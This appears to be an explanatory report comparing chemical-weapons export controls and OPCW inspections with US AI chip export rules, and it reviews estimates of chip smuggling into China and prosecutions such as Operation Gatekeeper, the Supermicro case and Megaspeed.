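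Some of the thiodiglycol came from Alcolac, a manufacturer in Baltimore. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* describes four shipments, totalling 500 tons, that the Brooklyn company Nu Kraft bought from Alcolac and sent to Antwerp and Rotterdam. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*, an official describes false export declarations and "phony destinations, circuitous routing and sham companies".

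The check on the end user failed. American officials relied on the destination that exporters gave, and Alcolac, which later pleaded guilty to knowingly breaking export law, had ignored warning signs about its customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient* recounts how customs agents in Baltimore uncovered the trade. The war was over by the time they charged van Anraat in early 1989. In December 2005, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and after appeals his sentence was 16 years and six months.

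Recovering his profits was harder. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* records that in 2010 a court ordered him to pay the state 3,493 euros, because it counted only profits it could link to the nine gas attacks in the case. An appeal court later raised the amount to 540,000 euros, according to the victims' lawyers.

Van Anraat's sales came before the treaty, which would make them harder today. His average shipment was about 56 tonnes, and a site that uses thiodiglycol must now declare it at one tonne. Exporting and importing governments also report their trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, country by country. If 500 tonnes left the United States for Belgium and never appeared in Belgian figures, the OPCW could ask why. But the two sets of figures often differ for innocent reasons, and they arrive months after the goods.

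The Belgian case concerned isopropanol, which is not on any of the schedules. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three companies of exporting 168 tonnes of it, along with acetone and other solvents, to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016. Isopropanol is rubbing alcohol, but it is also used to make the nerve agent sarin, which the Syrian government had used on civilians. The European Union therefore required a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria. The companies had no licence and said they hadn't known they needed one. The court fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The case didn't establish that any of the isopropanol was used to make sarin.

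Here the EU had identified the right chemical and the right country, but enforcement failed at the border, where shipments went through for more than two years without the required licence. Belgian customs eventually brought a prosecution, which the magazine Knack and the Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, made public in April 2018, over a year after the last shipment. OPCW inspections would probably not have caught the shipments, because the treaty's rules for unlisted chemicals apply to the plants that make them, not the firms that trade them.

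Companies sometimes report their own violations. In 2004 three subsidiaries of the chemical company Rohm and Haas agreed to pay $647,500 for exporting thiodiglycol without licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Recent Developments in Trade in Chemical Products*. Rohm and Haas had disclosed the violations after buying Morton International. The company's disclosure is encouraging, but the controls had not uncovered the exports.

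### How long it took to list Novichok

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the poison. The Novichoks weren't on any schedule at the time. Treaty members agreed in November 2019 to add them to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), it was the first amendment to the schedules since the treaty began. It added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical.

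For a treaty with 193 members, 27 months is fairly quick. The missile regime's 35 members debated the American drone proposal for about as long and never agreed. But the delay is much longer if measured from when governments could first have acted. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. Governments were reluctant to discuss the agents openly, partly because would-be poisoners could learn from a public list which molecules work. They added the agents to the schedules only after someone had used one in an English city.

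The general purpose criterion made the Salisbury attack illegal even before the Novichok agents were listed. Listing them added the one-tonne ceiling, the duty to declare production, and strict rules on transfers, none of which would have stopped a government from secretly making a few grams. In August 2020, two months after the listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent. The OPCW's laboratories found that this molecule wasn't on the expanded schedules.

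### What inspectors can't see

In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide. India received 25 of them, and another 22 in 2023, according to its national treaty authority, NACWC (2024). Of the 383 inspections India had received by June 2024, 217 were at plants making unlisted chemicals, 100 were for Schedule 2, 51 for Schedule 3 and 15 for Schedule 1. The OPCW has therefore spent much of its effort in India on plants that could be converted to make weapons, rather than on listed chemicals.

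The treaty limits how often inspectors can visit. For Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. India received 20 in both 2014 and 2017, according to NACWC figures. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, and each additional site then lowers the chance of inspection for the others. If a country declared 1,000 sites, each would be inspected about once every 50 years on average.

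A more serious limitation is that routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) describes their aim as essentially to check that a site's declaration is accurate. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, whether or not it has been declared, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

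Very small quantities can also escape the system legally, because a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. The OPCW notes that a few milligrams of some nerve agents can kill. The thresholds are therefore much better suited to stopping an army from stockpiling poison gas than to preventing a murder. In the terms used earlier for AI, chemicals are like chips when the threat is war, because the harm grows with the quantity, but more like stolen model weights when the threat is assassination.

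Syria is the clearest case of a government deceiving the inspectors. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which was destroyed under international supervision. For years afterwards the OPCW reported gaps and contradictions in Syria's declarations but couldn't resolve them. The government fell in December 2024. The Australia Group (2026) welcomed a May 2026 OPCW report of a "significant discovery" of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. The inspectors had been right to doubt the declarations, but they needed a new government's cooperation to find out what Syria had left out.

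### What the missile regime lacks

Even those doubts could not have arisen under the missile regime, because its members don't declare their missiles and it has no inspectors. Its export rules are a political promise, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, which a government breaks if it hides nerve gas. The convention also requires members to make the forbidden acts crimes under their own laws, so its bans cover companies and individuals as well as governments.

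These powers have worked best on weapons that governments admitted to having. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. The treaty has been much weaker against governments that conceal weapons, but its obligations don't lapse when a government falls. Syria's new leaders inherited the duty to declare and destroy what their predecessors had hidden, and they are now working with the OPCW to do so.

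## How do country tiers for AI chips work?

The United States sets the main country tiers for AI chips and can change them alone, whereas the missile regime can't change its list unless 35 governments agree. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the United States also claims legal control over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is therefore still subject to BIS's rules.

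Since January 2025, BIS has published a ranking of every country and abandoned it before companies had to comply. It has also eased sales of some chips to China, then made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries. Under the current rules, a seller has to know who owns its customers as well as where they are.

### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The top group was the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips with few limits. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, which would get almost no chips. The middle group was every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Malaysia.

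Each country in the middle group had a cap of 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that trains most AI models), according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A country could raise its cap to 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

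BIS set the caps in TPP so that a country couldn't get more computing power by buying better chips. The basic allowance was 790 million TPP through 2027. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The allowance was therefore enough for about 49,900 H100s.

Several kinds of sale didn't count towards the caps, which made them looser than they looked. A buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. One licence exception let companies from the allied countries buy chips for use in those countries, and another covered chips sent abroad for design and manufacturing.

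Companies that passed a security review could become "verified end users" and buy far more chips. An approved company from an allied country could put up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country. An approved company based in the middle group could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. A country with a few approved companies could have received many times its nominal cap.

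The White House argued that the caps left plenty of computing power for foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses while limiting the risk of diversion. Critics objected to the ranking of countries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that it put friendly countries such as Poland, Israel and India in the second tier, and that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones. US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It gave similar reasons, saying the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

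BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, keeping the manufacturing exception. Nobody ever had to obey the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have worked. To enforce them, BIS would have had to add up every exporter's sales to more than a hundred countries and rely on the chips staying where they were delivered.

### A licence that follows the owner

Despite these changes, one requirement has stayed in force since 17 November 2023. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Cuba, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. Of these countries, China matters most for AI, and US export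 rules treat Hong Kong as part of it.

The location of the buyer's data centre makes no difference. If a Shenzhen company's German subsidiary orders H100s for a building in Frankfurt, the seller needs a licence, although a German-owned company next door could buy them without one. Without this rule, a Chinese company could avoid the restrictions by setting up an office abroad.

The Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether the requirement still applied. In January 2025 the rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it wouldn't enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. A year after announcing that it wouldn't enforce the new system, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements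 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. The guidance also said that genuine data centre operators didn't have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The review covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, and the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026).

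Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US customer's order or use factory capacity needed to make chips for US customers. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 300,000 to China, six times the basic cap the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland, provided BIS approved the licences.

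The other conditions concern what happens in China. The buyer must screen its own customers, keep the chips physically secure and prevent unauthorised people from using them remotely. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and can't sell to prohibited military users. BIS can use the exporter's records to check the sales ratio and laboratory tests to check the chips, but it has no comparable way to check who is using a data centre in China.

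The change applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

### Why renting was allowed

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips abroad could still legally rent time on chips someone else owned. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export controls. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

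On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a 132-page interim final rule to restrict such rentals, and it took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Macau Daily Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had drawn attention to the subject. The Singapore company rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting other chips to China.

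The rule doesn't ban rentals outright. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews the applications case by case. (Congress has separately considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export control law.)

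The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if that owner or operator wasn't a party to the original sale. The control also covers chips built into servers made outside the United States. Morrison Foerster note that it lacks the allowance, found in many export controls, for foreign products with a small enough share of American parts.

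### The 758th chip

BIS draws the line at 12,000,000 TPP. For H100s the sum is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s, totalling 11,984,824 TPP, to a Chinese company without this licence. A 758th chip would bring the total to 12,000,656 and exceed the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, the 334th chip would exceed it.

A set of 758 H100s would be a small part of a modern data centre. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 758 chips fill 95 servers. At ten kilowatts per server, they draw about one megawatt. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or an average of about 200 megawatts each.

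The threshold is better suited to slowing Chinese developers than to stopping them, because 757 chips are still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Spread over 757 H100s, that comes to about 3,700 hours, or five months. A company just below the line could repeat that training run, though it would struggle to keep up with rivals using tens of thousands of newer chips.

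An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and another 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. The chemical weapons treaty has no similar rule for adding together the output of two factories that each make 25 tonnes.

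Renting from separate companies is harder to regulate. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of four unrelated operators, none of which can see the others' contracts. It could then try to coordinate the work over the internet, or use each cluster for a different job. BIS might argue that coordinating the work links the data centres, but an operator could comply only if it knew about the coordination.

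### The exemption for recommendation systems

Rentals for "commercial recommender systems" don't need this licence, whatever their size. These systems choose which videos a social media app shows or which products an online shop suggests. BIS exempts them because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could spare a good deal of business in Malaysia from the requirement, since data centres there also serve social media and shopping companies.

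The exemption is hard to apply because the same chips can run a recommendation system in the evening and train a language model overnight. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both on a large scale. Cloud companies usually promise not to look inside their customers' jobs, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's account or find another way to check it. Heavy traffic between chips over several weeks might suggest a large training run, but it could also come from training a recommendation system.

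### What an operator must know about its customers

The rule applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Group D:5 or Macau.

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 900 H100s to a Japanese cloud company. The Japanese company has no Chinese owners, but it gives a developer in Beijing access to 800 of the chips. The developer then has indirect access to 12.7 million TPP, so the arrangement needs a licence, even though no Chinese company appears in the operator's accounts. To learn about the developer, the operator must ask the Japanese company who its customers are, which the company may regard as a trade secret.

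The operator also rents 1,000 chips to a Singapore games company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The Singapore register may show only the Cayman company, so the operator has to trace the ownership to the top. If a Chinese investment fund held 20 per cent instead, the games company would probably have no Chinese parent, but the operator would still need to find out who controlled it. If a company passes the check in March and a Chinese buyer acquires it in June, the operator then needs a licence, even though the chips and the rental contract are the same.

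Checking ownership is much harder than counting chips. The operator can read the number of H100s off its own equipment list, but it depends on others for the facts about ownership. The exact threshold of 12,000,000 TPP therefore makes the rule look somewhat more precise than it is.

### Five more countries

The November rule also restored older licence requirements for countries on several US watch lists, including one for missile proliferation concerns that covers Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

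Buyers in these five countries don't need a licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report the sale. For example, Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But the licence requirement for remote access would still apply if Google rented more than 12,000,000 TPP there to a Chinese company.

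For the most advanced chips, the main cases now look like this:

| Buyer or operator | Location of the chips | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Yes; case-by-case review for H200-class chips sent from the US, presumption of denial for better ones |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia or Germany | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Yes |
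| US company | Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| German company | Germany | No |
| Any foreign data centre renting over 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company | Any country outside the US | Yes, with case-by-case review |

Under the rules in the table, a Chinese company that wants 1,000 H200s in Germany faces a presumption of denial if it buys them, but case-by-case review if a German data centre buys them and rents them out. There is some logic in this, because a German owner can cut the company off. But the result is odd, because renting gives the company the same computing power for as long as the contract lasts.

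### The 90-day deadline and the first objections

Data centres that were already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't take back the chips, and it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business. But it can stop the company from buying the next generation of chips. That should worry operators that plan to expand more than it worries those that have already bought all the chips they need.

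Operators have to prepare for the deadline before they know the final rules. BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, which the export control statute allows, and is accepting comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. The firm also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely to be "contestable". Operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and they could face investigations over rentals they had good reason to think were legal.

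Supporters think BIS should have acted sooner. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers might now struggle to find funding. An unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian project, guessed that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", though he added that some operators had reserved electricity mainly to lock in the price. Still, the rule seems to have made investors cautious before BIS had enforced it against anyone.

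Malaysia's government has partly cooperated. Its trade minister asked Washington to explain the licence requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them.

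On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on that cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He was talking about factories, and the November rule mainly covers chips in data centres, so the two governments may not be as far apart as his speech suggested. But BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, and it hasn't said how much help it expects from a government that also wants Chinese investment.

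## How many restricted chips are diverted, and who gets caught?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China by the end of 2025, accounting for roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. American prosecutors have since brought several large cases, mostly against traders, brokers and sales staff rather than the Chinese companies that wanted the chips.

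### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling seems to have started slowly after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that smuggling was limited but might grow. By 2024 it had grown a great deal. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

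The CNAS researchers drew on reports from six news outlets and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. They then ran a simulation many times with different guesses about how many front companies existed and how many chips each bought. Some of the simulated smugglers were shell companies that bought small lots from resellers. Others were working cloud companies that bought large lots from manufacturers and sent part of them to China.

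Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best current estimate, which is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s were diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for the actual number of chips is lower, at about 466,000, because newer chips are more powerful. A B200, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

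Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. The first started with cases from indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both have such wide margins of error. The second estimate, for example, assumes that a seller usually handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

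The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose the known cases put 150,000 H100-equivalents into China. The total would be 1.5 million if a tenth of smuggling is detected, 600,000 if a quarter is, and under 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI considers all of these rates plausible and takes a quarter as its median, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent, though chip smuggling may not resemble either one. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and neither has gone to trial.

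Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips at the price of about $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. But national trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as they do for chemicals.

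Searching for individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would have missed any declared as, for example, "computer parts".

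By the median estimate, the controls clearly failed if their aim was to deny China these chips, but they look more successful if the aim was to limit quantity. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, so smugglers got the equivalent of about one in fifteen. The evidence on cost is mixed. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

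### Rented chips are a separate count

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. No chip crossed a border, and renting the computers was generally legal at the time.

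China may get more computing power from renting computers remotely than from smuggling chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from Chinese chipmakers and remotely rented computers. Epoch AI cites a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips, which would be about a sixth of that supply. Epoch AI's own estimate of the smuggled share is closer to a third, partly because its total excludes rented computers.

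Since November 2026, a large unlicensed rental can also be a violation. Such rentals won't appear in customs records or Chinese resale listings, so researchers will need another way to count them.

### Operation Gatekeeper

One of the clearest cases is Operation Gatekeeper, in which Alan Hao Hsu, who bought many of the chips, pleaded guilty to smuggling on 10 October 2025, along with his Houston company, Hao Global. A US attorney described the company as a shell with virtually no assets, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2025). The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That was about 7,000 chips, of which Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

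The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the scheme from court papers. Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. He told its compliance staff that the first batch, up to 480 chips, was for an American end user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the chips from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. For the next order, 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and nothing in the court papers suggests it took part.

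BIS agents stopped part of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025, about three months after the first batch had left the country. Prosecutors allege that the ring then switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and sent the chips to Canada as "adapters". In May someone told investigators about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents quietly removed them. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips and paid a $1 million ransom into a bank account that the government controlled.

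Investigators broke up the ring about seven months after Hsu's first purchase, which is quick for these cases. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over a much larger scheme. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false records naming it as the end user. Prosecutors allege that a shipping firm then repacked servers in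 unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The alleged cover-up shows how little a warehouse visit can prove. Before Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replica servers. They had thousands of these replicas and later prepared some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

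Prosecutors didn't say in March what first raised suspicion. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. The scheme's purchases began in 2024, one to two years before the arrests.

Sun has since pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. He entered the plea on 8 October to four counts, including obstruction of justice, Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Liaw denies the charges and will go on trial in March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors first charged him. Supermicro isn't a defendant, and prosecutors treat its compliance team as a victim of the deception.

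Other cases have taken longer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports that agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on 1 October 2026. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came at least 21 months after the last of them. By then Nvidia had released a newer generation of chips.

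### Megaspeed

The evidence of diversion is less clear for Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose rentals drew attention to remote access. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't show that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

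The company's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China, and a Chinese parent company would have triggered the licence requirement.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the case against Liaw and Chang. They allege that the men diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that this was apparently the first time US law enforcement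 had officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The charges came about three years after the company began importing chips.

Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed or Nvidia, and US officials say Nvidia has cooperated, according to International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026). Megaspeed's only official penalty so far is its blacklisting in November 2026. The new charges also complicate Epoch AI's list, which treats Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer as separate cases and so counts twice any servers involved in both.

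Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia found this hard to control because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia had by then put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letters would show what Nvidia had been warned about, which could matter legally and partly determines whether it should have acted sooner.

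### What BIS has to work with

According to CNAS, BIS had a 2025 budget of $191 million for everything it controls, of which about $55 million went to export enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in just three press-reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64 per cent.

Even the larger budget is small compared with the trade. In March 2025 alone, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion in computer systems to Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware. That was nearly ten times BIS's annual budget. Much of this trade was presumably legitimate, which makes the illegal part harder to find. BIS has also been losing staff steadily since the start of 2025, The Wire China reports.

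The November 2026 rule gives the bureau more work, because exporters now need licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and didn't show that new licences would help more than better enforcement of the old rules. The objection is fair, because Hsu and the Supermicro defendants allegedly lied about the end user and could have lied on a licence application too. An application would also have let BIS check the buyer before the servers left, but only if it had staff available.

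### When smuggling pays

An invented example shows what enforcement has to achieve. A smuggler expects to make $2 million on a shipment. If the authorities catch him, he loses that profit and pays a $10 million penalty. With p as the chance of being caught, his expected gain in millions of dollars is

(1 − p) × 2 − p × 10 = 2 − 12p.

His expected profit per shipment falls to zero when p is one in six. At 10 per cent, he can expect to make $800,000, and at 25 per cent, to lose $1 million.

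Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent is above that threshold, but it measures the share of smuggled computing power that eventually comes to light, not a smuggler's chance of being penalised. Someone may notice the chips without finding the person who sent them, which may be why smuggling continues.

The penalty also has to be collectable. If the smuggler works through a shell company with $1 million in the bank and nobody can reach his other assets, the most he can lose is the profit plus $1 million. His expected gain in millions of dollars is then 2 − 3p, where p is the chance of being caught, so smuggling is profitable on average unless that chance is at least two in three.

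Delay weakens the penalty further. A smuggler who completes 20 shipments before his arrest has made $40 million. If the court can tie him to only one of them, he pays $10 million, gives back $2 million and keeps the rest. (Dutch courts had similar trouble recovering Frans van Anraat's profits from selling mustard gas ingredients to Iraq.)

These figures don't include the risk of prison, which probably frightens people more than fines do. Liaw faces up to 20 years on the most serious charge. But prison deters only people the United States can arrest, and Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. A dealer in Shenzhen who never travels therefore mainly risks losing his supply of chips.

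### Could chips prove where they are?

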